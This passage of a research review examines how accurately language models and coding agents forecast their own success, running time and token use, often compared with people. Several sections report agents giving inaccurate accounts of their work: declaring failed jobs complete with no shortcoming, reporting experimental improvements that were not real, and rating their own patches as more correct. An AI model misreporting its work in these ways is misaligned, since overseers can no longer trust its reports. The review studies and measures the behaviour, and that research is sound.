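People's confidence also seems to respond more to difficulty than models' does. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, asked people and models for yes-or-no answers with a confidence rating. People were right 66% of the time and thought they were right 70% of the time, a much smaller gap than for models of similar accuracy. They rated nearly 35% of their answers as no better than a coin toss. People's overconfidence shrank as they became less certain, while the models' grew.

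The models gave these ratings together with their answers, which may be part of the problem. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) asked models how many questions in each group of ten they could answer correctly, then asked for the answers separately. They tested GPT-4o this way on 100 fairly easy factual questions and 100 hard ones.

| GPT-4o | Easier questions | Harder questions |
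|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with each answer | 77% | 87% |
| Share correct | 74% | 31% |
| Forecast made without answering | 75% | 25% |
| Share correct | 74% | 36% |

GPT-4o was more confident on the harder questions when it answered and rated its confidence together. But it expected to do much worse on them when it only had to forecast its score, and that forecast was 11 points too low.

The same method reduced overconfidence on expert-level science questions for GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Claude 3. But it made some forecasts for easy subjects too low. Llama answered 90% of college biology questions correctly, and its calibration error there rose from about 1 point to 17. Llama's and Claude's forecasts also varied little as their accuracy changed. Some of their improvement on hard questions may therefore come from lower forecasts in general rather than a better sense of which questions are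 hard.

Xu and colleagues compared these results with experiments that Moore and Healy published in 2008, in which people underestimated their scores on easy tests and overestimated them on hard ones. The models showed the same pattern, but their estimates varied less with difficulty. The comparison is loose because the original questions were unavailable and the models answered different ones.

In another test, Xu and colleagues told the models to answer as an expert or as a layperson. The models stated higher confidence as experts and lower confidence as laypeople, but their accuracy hardly changed. A model's stated forecast therefore seems to depend at least partly on how confident that kind of speaker would usually sound.

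All of these comparisons use short questions. Barkan and colleagues did not ask people to forecast their success on the coding tasks, and note that doing so for long tasks would be far more expensive than for trivia. The quiz results may not apply to longer work. People were at most 8 points overconfident in the three studies with advance forecasts, whereas Buehler's students were 37 points overconfident about finishing their school projects on time. Even if agents look more overconfident than people on quizzes, that is weak evidence that they would be worse at forecasting a week's work.

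### Forecasts read from a model's internal activity

A model's internal activity may contain a better forecast than the one it states. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested this with a very simple probe. They recorded the activity in one layer of a model just after it had read a trivia question and before it wrote anything. They averaged these records over the questions the model went on to answer correctly, and again over those it got wrong. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and the probe measures how far a new question lies along it:

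$$w = \mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

Here $h$ is the activity for the new question and $\mu$ is the midpoint between the two averages. The score ranks questions but isn't a probability, so it can have an AUROC but not a calibration error.

They compared the probe with the model's stated forecast and with a third predictor, which used only a numerical summary of the question's text produced by a different model. The probe and the third predictor were trained on the same record of right and wrong answers, using only the general trivia. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, the largest of the six models tested.

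| Questions | Probe | Stated forecast | Text-only predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| General trivia | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Famous people's birth years | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Olympic medals | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Maths word problems | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

The probe was more accurate than the stated forecast on all four kinds of factual question for all six models. On simple arithmetic, it was more accurate for every model except Llama, whose stated forecast was better. On word problems, which take several steps, no method did much better than chance for any model.

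On the trivia it had learned from, the text-only predictor beat the probe for five of the six models, but the probe was nearly always better on other factual topics. This suggests that the probe detects something about what each model knows, as well as which questions look hard.

The comparison somewhat favors the probe, because it was trained on a record of the model's successes and failures, while the model made its stated forecasts without one. However, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that a record of about 160 questions was enough for the probe to work well. The information was in the model and easy to extract, but the model's stated forecasts on factual questions reflected it poorly.

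The probe failed on word problems, and the 2022 forecasts trained on trivia also transferred poorly to them. Probes trained on maths do better. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes on maths and coding problems, again using only activity from before the model began its answer. For GPT-OSS-20B on maths, the AUROC was 0.78 when the model reasoned briefly. It fell to 0.64 when the model reasoned at length, while the share of problems solved rose from 87% to 92%. A more complex probe reached 0.76 with the longer reasoning, so the activity still contained much of the information, but in a form that was harder to read.

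On coding problems, the probes added less than their scores suggest. For one small coding model, the probe scored 0.91, but a predictor that used only the words in the problem scored 0.86. For another, the word-based predictor did slightly better. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not compare their probes with stated forecasts, so their results don't show which would be better on maths or code.

They also used about 4,000 maths competition problems to compare what is hard for students with what is hard for a model. The probes' predictions had correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 with how hard students found a problem, but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's own success rate. The latter correlation was lowest when the model reasoned most. A model that judged its chances by how hard a problem would be for people would misjudge problems that are hard for people but not for the model, or the reverse. The experiment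 doesn't establish that models do this when they state a forecast, but it would be an easy mistake for a model trained mostly on human writing.

These probes read a model's activity before it answers an individual question, but an agent on a long task learns much of what decides its success only after it starts. The same is true on a smaller scale when a model reasons through one problem. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) reports that probes can predict early in the reasoning whether the final answer will be right, and that their predictions generally improve as the reasoning continues.

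## How forecasts change during and after the work

An agent halfway through a task has read the relevant files and seen some of its attempts work or fail, so its forecast ought to be better than it was at the start. Suppose an agent gives each of 100 tasks a 40% chance of success, and completes 40 of them. Halfway through, it can tell that 50 runs are going well and 50 badly, so it changes its forecasts to 70% and 10%. If 35 of the promising runs and 5 of the others succeed, the agent is as well calibrated as before, but its Brier score has improved from 0.24 to 0.15 and its AUROC from 0.5 to about 0.81.

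The average forecast in this example stays at 40%, as it should for any well-calibrated forecaster. An agent that expects to be more confident later should raise its forecast now:

$$E[\,p_{\text{later}} \mid \text{what the agent knows now}\,] = p_{\text{now}}$$

The forecast for a single task can rise or fall as the work goes on. Over many tasks, good forecasts should spread apart while their average stays the same. If the average rises or falls, the forecasts were biased at some stage.

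### Forecasts by the agent doing the work

Barkan and colleagues tested whether forecasts improve during the work. They used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent must fix a reported problem in a real software project. The agent gave a forecast after each of up to 70 tool calls and another after submitting its work. They told the agent that the experiment was about the accuracy of its forecasts, not its success at the tasks, and that some tasks might be impossible for it. They tested ten models, counting GPT-5.1 with and without private reasoning as two.

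Most of the models' forecasts did not improve as they went along. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident on average, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. Four of the ten models were significantly better at telling their successes from their failures after submitting than after their first tool call: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 without reasoning. Barkan and colleagues had expected reasoning models to do better, because reasoning training might teach a model to notice when it should change course, but these models did about as well as the others or worse.

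The Sonnet models' AUROC rose over the early steps and then fell below its starting value. The models became confident of success quickly on the tasks they would complete and more slowly on the tasks they would fail. An invented example with four tasks shows how this produces the rise and fall.

| Stage | Forecasts for two tasks it will complete | Forecasts for two tasks it will fail | AUROC | Overconfidence |
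|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tool call | 65%, 85% | 60%, 70% | 0.75 | 20 points |
| Early in the work | 90%, 95% | 65%, 70% | 1 | 30 points |
| Late in the work | 95%, 95% | 95%, 95% | 0.5 | 45 points |

Early on, the agent's confidence rises mostly on tasks that are going well, which separates its forecasts for those tasks from the rest. Those forecasts then have little room left to rise, and the forecasts for failing tasks catch up. Overconfidence grows throughout, even while AUROC is improving.

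Several Sonnet models discriminated much better again once they had submitted their work and reflected on it. The question had also changed, from whether the agent would fix the problem with its remaining tool calls to whether its edits had fixed it. The new message added that tests were about to check the edits. Either the reflection or the new wording could have helped.

Each model attempted each task once, so its AUROC may partly reflect task difficulty. Hathidara had a small agent attempt each task several times to separate task difficulty from insight into a particular attempt. After training in forecasting, the agent could tell from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail. It was less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

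### Forecasts by a fresh copy of the model

Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempt 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, in runs of up to about 15 minutes. Solutions to SWE-bench Pro tasks change 107 lines of code in four files on average. Separate copies of each model forecast its success: one before the run, others from the record of the run when it was 25%, 50% and 75% complete, and one from the finished patch. None of the forecasters could run code to test a solution.

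| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast in advance | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average forecast after the fact | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC in advance | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the fact | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Brier score in advance | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Brier score after the fact | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.36 |

All of these forecasts were far too high. Always forecasting 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25, better than any in the table. Gemini's advance forecasts averaged 99%, which left almost no room to rate one task above another. Across all models and kinds of forecast, 62% of forecasts for failed runs were 70% or higher, while only 11% of forecasts for successful runs were below 30%.

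The advance forecasts had a slightly better AUROC for all three models, although the after-the-fact forecasters had more information. The differences are well within the margin of error. For Claude, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.49 to 0.78 in advance and from 0.42 to 0.67 after the fact. Because the three models attempted the same 100 tasks, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across three separate experiments would be. The results don't establish that seeing the patch made the forecasts worse, but they give no sign that it helped, except when the prompt told the forecaster to look for bugs, which reduced overconfidence.

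The mid-run forecasts look better at first sight.

| Model | Share of run completed | Average forecast | Overconfidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 25% | 67% | 32 points | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| | 50% | 63% | 28 points | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| | 75% | 47% | 12 points | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25% | 87% | 65 points | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| | 50% | 80% | 58 points | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| | 75% | 67% | 45 points | 0.54 | 0.64 |
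| Claude Opus 4.5 | 25% | 58% | 31 points | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| | 50% | 37% | 10 points | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| | 75% | 17% | −10 points | 0.21 | 0.52 |

Confidence fell during the run for all three models, which Kaddour and colleagues call "cold feet". GPT's calibration error fell from 0.32 to 0.19, but its AUROC stayed close to 0.5 because its confidence fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. The drop therefore reduced GPT's overconfidence without helping anyone decide which runs to stop.

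Claude's confidence fell in 97% of its runs. It fell by an average of 46 points in the runs that succeeded and 38 points in those that failed, so a larger drop was, if anything, weakly associated with success. Gemini is a partial exception because its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, but it completed only 22 tasks, too few for a precise estimate, and the size of its drop in confidence was not significantly related to the outcome.

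After falling for most of the run, the forecasts jumped when the patch was finished. Claude's average forecast rose from 17% three quarters of the way through the run to 61% afterward, and GPT's rose from 47% to 73%. The increase was unjustified, because the same share of runs succeeded regardless of when the forecast was made. The most likely reason for it is that a partial run shows dead ends and unsolved problems, while a finished patch does not. A forecaster may take these as signs of failure, even though successful runs contain them too.

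### Why confidence rose in one experiment and fell in the other

The Sonnet models in the experiment by Barkan and colleagues grew more confident as they worked, while the forecasters in the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues grew less confident. The Sonnet models were judging their own work in progress, whereas the forecasters were fresh copies of the model reading a run they had not produced. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that a working agent may tend to defend an approach it has already chosen. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models rate the same patch as more correct in the conversation where they wrote it than in a new one.

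The two experiments also differ in their models, tasks and prompts. Kaddour and colleagues told the mid-run forecasters to consider whether the approach was sound and to look for signs of confusion, which invites doubt. Barkan and colleagues asked only how likely success was, given the progress so far. They also kept finished runs in their averages, so if an agent submitted its work after 30 tool calls, its last forecast also counted for calls 31 to 70. Their late averages therefore include many forecasts from agents that had just decided their work was complete, whereas all of Kaddour and colleagues' mid-run forecasts were about unfinished work.

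Working agents don't always become more confident, either. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked working agents for a forecast at every step of long research tasks. GPT-4o's average forecast fell from 77% halfway through to 65% at the end, in runs of which only 31% succeeded. Fresh copies aren't always cautious, since they gave the high forecasts for finished patches. The difference between working agents and fresh copies may partly explain why forecasts drifted in opposite directions, but the evidence doesn't isolate its effect. A direct test would ask both for a forecast at the same point in the same run.

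### Forecasts before and after a change of direction

In Li and colleagues' research tasks, agents searched the web for hard-to-find facts or worked on expert-level exam questions. Five open-weight models attempted each task eight times, with up to 80 tool calls per run. Besides recording stated confidence, the researchers calculated several measures from the probabilities the models assigned to their own words. Halfway through a run, none of these measures had an average AUROC above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70. At the last step, the AUROC for stated confidence rose to 0.85.

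Li and colleagues attribute this jump to changes of direction. In one task, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and became an ambassador in the 1970s. Over four searches, it looked for the ambassador, then the Nobel laureate, then both together, and its confidence fell from 70% to 55%. Then it opened a page about Francis L. Bartels, the right answer, and its confidence rose to 85% and later to 95%. The early estimates had little to do with the final answer because they were about lines of search that the agent soon dropped.

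The researchers searched the runs for phrases that signal a change of direction, such as "let me try a different approach". They found at least one in 87% of the runs on BrowseComp, the main set of web-search questions, and an average of 8.5 per run. In the five steps before the last change of direction, stated confidence had a correlation of less than 0.15 with whether the answer was right. Five steps after it, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the steps after the last change are also closer to the end, when the agent has more evidence.

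The weak mid-run forecasts would be of little use for deciding which runs to stop. Stopping every run with a forecast below 90% at the halfway point would have caught 96% of the failures. But 64% of the stopped runs would have been failures, compared with 62% of all runs, so stopping runs at random would have worked almost as well. Models working under a token budget in *BAGEN* (2026) also recognized failure late, mostly judging doomed runs feasible until the last fifth of the budget.

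Mid-run forecasts were more informative on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. For the three models tested, the AUROC was 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through and 0.79 to 0.87 at the end. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because commands change files, and an agent that has changed many files can't start again as easily as one that has only read web pages. The agents did change direction less often on these tasks.

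This makes the poor mid-run forecasts on SWE-bench Pro harder to explain, because those tasks also involve changing files. The forecasters there were fresh copies reading a record of the run, and a working agent may know something about its run that such a reader misses. Or the Terminal-Bench tasks may vary more in difficulty, which would make the runs easier to rank.

The final forecasts differ even more, with an average AUROC of 0.85 on the research tasks and between 0.51 and 0.58 for finished patches on SWE-bench Pro. In a research task, an agent that finds a headmaster who fits every clue has good reason to think its answer is right, but a patch can look right in every line and still fail a test that the forecaster hasn't seen.

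### Reassurance from work that looks right

One task in the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues was to add a new dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. The browser displays pages with a component built on Chromium, the software behind Google's Chrome, and the patch had to pass the setting to that component. The advance forecaster gave a 45% chance of success. The main risk it identified was that the task required knowing Chromium's exact name for the setting without documentation to check. The after-the-fact forecaster saw a patch that added the setting, checked which version of the component was installed, and suppressed some options where necessary. It concluded that the "logic seems sound" and gave an 82% chance of success, but the patch failed.

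The second forecaster could not check the name any better than the first. A wrong name looks much like a right one, and the forecaster couldn't run the browser to find out. But once the patch filled in a specific name for the setting, the forecast no longer reflected any doubt about what the setting was called. Kaddour and colleagues describe this as anchoring on surface plausibility, meaning that the forecaster starts from how reasonable the patch looks and doesn't adjust far enough.

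The case is a clear example of the mistake, but a 37-point jump is not typical. On average, forecasts made after the work were 3 points higher than those made before it for GPT, 3 points lower for Claude and 22 points lower for Gemini. Seeing a finished patch evidently lowers confidence in some cases and raises it in others, but these changes have little to do with whether the patch works.

More recent models can also accept wrong patches that look right. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 patches that other agents had written for Django, a tool for building websites. All the patches had passed the usual tests, but stricter tests showed that 55 were wrong. The reviewers could write and run their own tests, but they still accepted between 45% and 78% of the wrong patches, depending on the model and the effort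 setting.

The reviewers could somewhat distinguish correct patches from wrong ones. Across all reviews, they rejected about 41% of the wrong patches and 9% of the correct ones. For 32 of the 55 patches labeled wrong, the original problem report may not have required the behavior that the stricter tests checked, so some of the acceptances may have been reasonable.

Agents' final reports are a rougher kind of after-the-fact forecast. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave nine models chains of 5 to 15 programming jobs. Each job built on the agent's own earlier code and had a limit of two to four hours. Overall, 65% of jobs failed, and in 52% of those failures the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no shortcoming. Of all jobs with such a report, 57% failed, so the report was only weak evidence of success.

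An agent's report that a job was complete without a shortcoming was a better sign of success from some models than from others. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 43% of its jobs, but only 26% of those it reported as complete without a shortcoming. For Grok 4.7, the figures were 86% and 82%. Agents rarely stopped because they ran out of time. Only 12% of the failed jobs came within five minutes of the limit.

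Many of the agents had tested their work, but against their own understanding of the job. An agent that misreads a specification will write tests that contain the same mistake, and passing them makes it more confident without good reason. Public tests can also mislead when they cover too little. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a program for laying out web pages that passed every public test but miscalculated the sizes of floating elements, such as pictures with text around them. Only two public tests covered this feature, compared with 22 hidden tests.

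Sometimes the agent had already seen the fault. A DeepSeek model got "not a number" where the documentation specified zero. The model accepted this result because the previous version of the code had also produced it, and stopped with more than three hours left.

Agents can misread progress in research too. In *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), agents ran experiments to improve a model's training and judged each result themselves. They reported improvements several times more often than they achieved them, because repeating the same experiment shifted the result more than most of the changes they tried. Of 324 follow-up experiments, 194 built on an improvement that wasn't real.

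### People's estimates during and after a task

People don't reliably judge their own performance more accurately after a task either. Their estimates did improve in the sketch-guessing study by Cash and colleagues, where a typical person's error fell from 3.0 sketches before the task to 2.4 afterward, while both chatbots' estimates got worse. Cash and colleagues suggest that people learn from doing the task, for example from how easily an answer comes to mind.

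Answering the popular culture questions, by contrast, didn't reduce people's typical error. Their forecasts had been about right on average, but afterwards they thought they had answered only 9.7 of the 22 questions correctly, fewer than they would expect from tossing a coin. ChatGPT's error didn't change and Gemini's grew, but both Claude models judged their scores more accurately after answering. Whether doing a task improves the estimate seems to depend on how much the task reveals about one's mistakes. People know when they can't make out a sketch, but they have little sense of whether a guess about baseball statistics is right.

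Plausible work reassures people as well. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with a coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it visibly failed its checks, and sometimes it passed them despite a hidden fault. People readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden faults, and those who missed them were often highly confident. Some ran checks too general to reveal the fault, and others saw evidence of it but misinterpreted it. They were judging an agent's work, not their own, so their situation most resembles that of the fresh copies that reviewed finished patches.

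It is less clear how people's forecasts change midway through a long project. The students in Buehler's studies gave their forecasts only once, so nobody knows whether they would have moved their finishing dates gradually or kept them until the dates were close. The thesis students still underestimated the time they needed when most of the work was behind them, which hints that optimism can last until late in a project. A closer comparison with agents would require asking people for a new date every few days until they finished.

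## Agents' forecasts of their own running time and token use

The planning fallacy is mainly an error about time, so the closest test for agents is to ask how long a task will take them. Unlike people, agents usually overestimate this time. But they usually underestimate how many tokens they will use.

### Forecasts of running time

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked three agents how many minutes each of 222 tasks would take them. The agents were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, both in Codex, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in Claude Code. The tasks came from 18 benchmarks and ranged from single exam questions to research projects that can take an agent hours. The agents did the same tasks in separate sessions, without a time limit or a requested duration.

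| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that were too high | 83% | 66% | 63% |
| Median forecast | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Median running time | 6 minutes | 10 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Average ratio of forecast to running time | 3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Typical error, in either direction | 3.8 times | 2.9 times | 2.6 times |
| Slope of forecast on running time | 0.89 | 1.12 | 0.89 |

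The average ratio shows whether an agent's forecasts are too long or too short overall, and the typical error shows how far off they are in either direction. Both are geometric means, so if an agent forecasts 20 minutes for one ten-minute run and 5 minutes for another, the errors cancel in the average ratio, but the typical error is a factor of two. Sol's error is mostly a consistent overestimate. Astra and Fable have only a small bias, and most of their error comes from forecasts that are much too long for some tasks and much too short for others. Astra's typical error is a factor of 2.9, even though it is good at working for a requested length of time.

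The slope measures how strongly the forecasts rise with the actual running time. It is the $\beta$ in

$$\log(\text{forecast}) = \alpha + \beta \log(\text{running time})$$

An agent that forecasts 15 minutes for every task has a slope of 0. An agent that always forecasts twice the true time has a slope of 1, because its forecasts, though wrong, grow in proportion to the running time. If one task takes ten times as long as another, its forecast is about 7.8 times as long at a slope of 0.89 and about 13 times as long at Astra's slope of 1.12.

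All three slopes are close to 1, so the agents could tell long tasks from short ones. However, this is easy when some tasks are exam questions and others are research projects. A preliminary study by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko used only one kind of task, in which the agent gets a working program and its documentation and must write its own version from scratch. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, two older models, usually forecast around 90 minutes, whatever the program. Their slopes were only 0.24 and 0.19.

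Opus nonetheless looked well calibrated. It forecast 99 minutes on average and took 85, and 64% of its forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the true time. GPT-5.5 forecast 72 minutes on average and took 17.5, and 1% of its forecasts were within the same factor. The difference was mostly luck, since Opus's runs happened to last about as long as it usually forecast. When its runs took less than 25 minutes, Opus overestimated by about as much as GPT-5.5 did on the same tasks.

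In a follow-up, Opus 5 and Sol made forecasts from the task description alone, from the description and the documentation, or from both after trying out the program. The extra information didn't consistently reduce their errors, and it led Sol to predict longer running times. In people, planning in more detail can lead to shorter predicted times.

Early stopping doesn't seem to be the main cause of the overestimates. Agents decide when to stop, so an agent that forecasts the time needed to do a job properly and then stops with the job half done will seem to have overestimated. Sol often stopped after about half an hour on the program-writing tasks, almost regardless of difficulty. But an earlier blog post about the project, *your agents are not time aware*, reports that the overestimates by Sol and Fable 5 were as large or larger among runs that scored at least 95%.

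### Tasks that take seconds

Garikaparthi found larger overestimates on shorter tasks. He asked four models to forecast how long they would take on 68 tasks, such as writing a haiku or fixing a bug. The models completed each task in a single response, and most responses took between 1 and 90 seconds. GPT-5's forecasts averaged 7.0 times the actual time and GPT-4o's averaged 4.4 times. Both models tended to give longer forecasts for tasks that took longer, with correlations of 0.55 for GPT-5 and 0.35 for GPT-4o.

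Two small open-weight models tended to underestimate their running time, whereas the larger models tested commonly overestimated theirs. The median forecast was 0.55 times the true time for OLMo3-7B and 0.78 times for Qwen3-8B, and neither model's forecasts correlated significantly with the true times. OLMo overestimated the time for the easiest tasks and underestimated it for the hardest, as one would expect from a model that gives similar forecasts for every task.

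Garikaparthi also asked the models which of two tasks would take them longer. The models were almost always right on randomly chosen pairs, whose durations often differed by a factor of two to four. He then picked 26 harder pairs. On these, the models were right between 46% and 58% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed.

In 11 of these pairs, the task that looked harder was the quicker one. For example, writing a simple counting program called FizzBuzz took 4.7 seconds, while the apparently easier task of swapping two variables took 20.3. GPT-5 chose correctly in only two of the 11 pairs, so it seems to have judged time by apparent difficulty. But the evidence is weak, because some of these pairs differed by less than a second and the other three models got five or six right.

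Forecasts also allowed too little time for a model's reasoning before it answered. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen wrote three to five times as many tokens, and its median forecast fell from 0.78 to 0.59 times the true time. If its forecasts hadn't changed at all, that ratio would have fallen to about a quarter or lower, so they must have included some of the extra reasoning time.

Garikaparthi's results on six agentic tasks, such as building a web page or refactoring old code, show that agents can also underestimate their running time. GPT-5 completed all six tasks in 41 to 75 seconds each, and its forecasts were 6 to 26 times the true time. GPT-4o completed only two. Four of its runs lasted about ten minutes, and for three of those it had forecast 0.4 to 0.8 times the true time. Six tasks are weak evidence, but they suggest that agents may overestimate the time for work that goes smoothly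 and underestimate it for work that goes badly.

### Forecasts for the model and for a human

A model that has read a great deal about how long jobs take people might, when asked how long it will need for a task, estimate how long a person would need. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested this in a preliminary study of 4,100 sessions with Fable 5 and Sol. They asked the models how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional".

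Fable's forecasts were about four times longer for the human than for itself, and Sol's were about three times longer. Other changes in wording had much smaller effects. Replacing "complete" with "finish", for instance, changed the forecasts by about 10%. Both models also forecast slightly shorter times for themselves than for a frontier AI agent.

The models therefore don't simply repeat human durations, though on short tasks they forecast that they would be no faster than a human. On long tasks, they forecast that they would be about ten times faster. One long task was to rewrite LuaJIT, a program that runs Lua code. Fable forecast 480 minutes (one working day) for itself and 240,000 minutes (about two years of work) for a human. Both models forecast that humans would do better mainly on a set of tasks that require using a computer's desktop with mouse and keyboard.

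A model might start from the human duration and shorten it too little, much as people adjust too little from a first guess. That would fit another result from the preliminary work, in which Fable 5 and Sol overestimated short tasks the most. But the wording test shows only that the models give different answers about different workers, not how they arrive at those answers.

The models also gave different reasons for their forecasts for humans and for themselves. They sometimes named the person who originally wrote the program when forecasting for a human, but for themselves they listed the technical steps and never mentioned being AI agents. This resembles the difference between the outside view and the inside view. An agent in a new session usually has no record of how long its earlier runs took, so it has little besides the steps to base its forecast on.

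### Forecasts of token use

For *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models forecast how many tokens they would use on the 500 repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Before forecasting, the agent could explore the code and run existing tests, but could not fix anything. It then forecast each stage of the work separately, including debugging and checking.

All eight models underestimated their token use. The error was larger for input tokens, which the model reads, than for output tokens, which it writes. Forecasts of input rose much less than actual input, which grew into the millions of tokens. The highest correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens.

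The instructions contained a worked example with an answer of about 1.27 million tokens, which might have biased the forecasts towards that figure. Bai and colleagues checked this by removing the example for Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, the two models that could still follow the instructions without it. Both then underestimated by even more, and their correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21, so the example had evidently been helping them.

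Token use is hard to predict partly because it varies from run to run. When an agent attempted the same task four times, its highest token count was on average about twice its lowest, and in extreme cases 30 times its lowest. This variation limits how accurate any forecast can be, but it doesn't explain why most of these forecasts were too low. Forecasts of a typical run would be too low only about half the time.

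Input tokens mount up because the model rereads the conversation at every step. Each time the harness calls the model, it sends everything so far, including the contents of files and the results of commands. If the conversation starts at $L$ tokens and each call adds $g$ more, then $n$ calls read a total of

$$nL + g\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

Suppose $L$ is 10,000 and $g$ is 2,000. An agent then reads 580,000 tokens over twenty calls and 1.96 million over forty. If it expects to need twenty calls but needs forty, it will underestimate its input by a factor of 3.4. If each call takes equally long, its running time will only about double. Providers charge much less for text that the model has recently read, but rereading was still the largest part of the bill in a detailed analysis of Sonnet 4.5's runs.

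The runs that used more tokens also contained more repeated viewing and editing of the same files. An agent that plans to read and edit a file only once will leave these extra tokens out of its forecast. Human judgments of a task's difficulty are also an unreliable guide to token use. Of the tasks that experts expected a developer to finish in under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour.

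A forecast can also include a range, which shows how uncertain the agent is. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested agents' ranges for their total token use, which were supposed to contain the true figure 90% of the time. The ranges agents gave before starting contained it only 53% of the time. This overconfidence resembles that of the students who missed most of the dates by which they were 99% sure they would finish.

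Ouyang and colleagues also trained a separate statistical model on records of past runs. The ranges it predicted contained the actual token count 82% of the time. But its single-number forecasts before the start were hardly more accurate than GPT-5.4's own on SWE-bench Verified, with an average error of 144,000 tokens against 152,000. Before a run begins, even good records of past runs seem to be of little help in predicting how many tokens it will use, though they can be used to estimate how uncertain the forecast should be.

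### Forecasts of what remains

An agent partway through a task can base its forecast on what it has used so far. *BAGEN* tested such forecasts on recordings of complete runs by five models. It replayed each run up to the end of every turn but the last, told the same model how much it had used, and asked how much more it would need. The model had to give a range or declare that it could no longer finish within the budget. Because the runs were already recorded, forecasting did not use up the task's budget.

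The models worked in four environments. They pushed boxes around a grid to solve Sokoban puzzles, searched for answers to questions, repaired software from SWE-bench, and managed a simulated warehouse with limited money, time and storage space.

The models underestimated more often than they overestimated in all 20 combinations of model and environment, and at every stage of the runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B were the most optimistic, while Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were the least biased. The models' ranges also often failed to contain the true figure. Even on successful runs, the highest success rate for these ranges was 50%, by Gemini in the warehouse. The highest on the software repairs was 44%, by GPT-5.2.

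One simple way to forecast resource use is to assume that it will continue at its average rate so far. In the warehouse, the models usually forecast storage use better than this rule did, especially early on, but for money the rule was often as accurate as the models. The models' forecasts therefore contained some information beyond the average rate, but not for every resource.

On runs that eventually failed, the models still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That forecast can be reasonable at the start of a run. Opus, for example, succeeded at 72% of the software repairs, so "feasible" was the better initial guess. It is harder to justify on the Sokoban puzzles, where three of the five models succeeded less than 40% of the time, and on any task as the budget runs down. The models' forecasts changed as runs progressed but didn't always improve.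 Gemini became better at judging which Sokoban runs could still succeed, while Qwen became worse at judging the software repairs.

### Why minutes run high and tokens run low

In a reply to a comment, *your agents are not time aware* says that BAGEN reached the opposite conclusion about budgets. Both results can be true, because running time depends on how fast a model writes as well as on how much. Suppose a run produces 30,000 output tokens at 80 tokens per second, which takes about 6 minutes. If the agent expected to write 20,000 tokens at 20 tokens per second, it would forecast about 17 minutes, underestimating its tokens by a third and overestimating its time by a factor of 2.7.

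This example is invented. None of these studies asked the same agent to forecast both minutes and tokens for the same runs. They also used different models, tasks and prompts, so some of the contrast may come from how the researchers asked. Researchers could test this directly by asking an agent, before a single set of runs, to forecast both figures and state the speed it assumes.

Agents probably lack the information to judge their own speed. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) points out that a model could calculate elapsed time from the length of its output, but only if it had its writing speed, which depends on the hardware and on how busy the provider is. In an example from Garikaparthi, 200 tokens of code take 4 seconds on a fast processor and 20 on a slower home computer, and the prompt doesn't indicate which one the model is running on.

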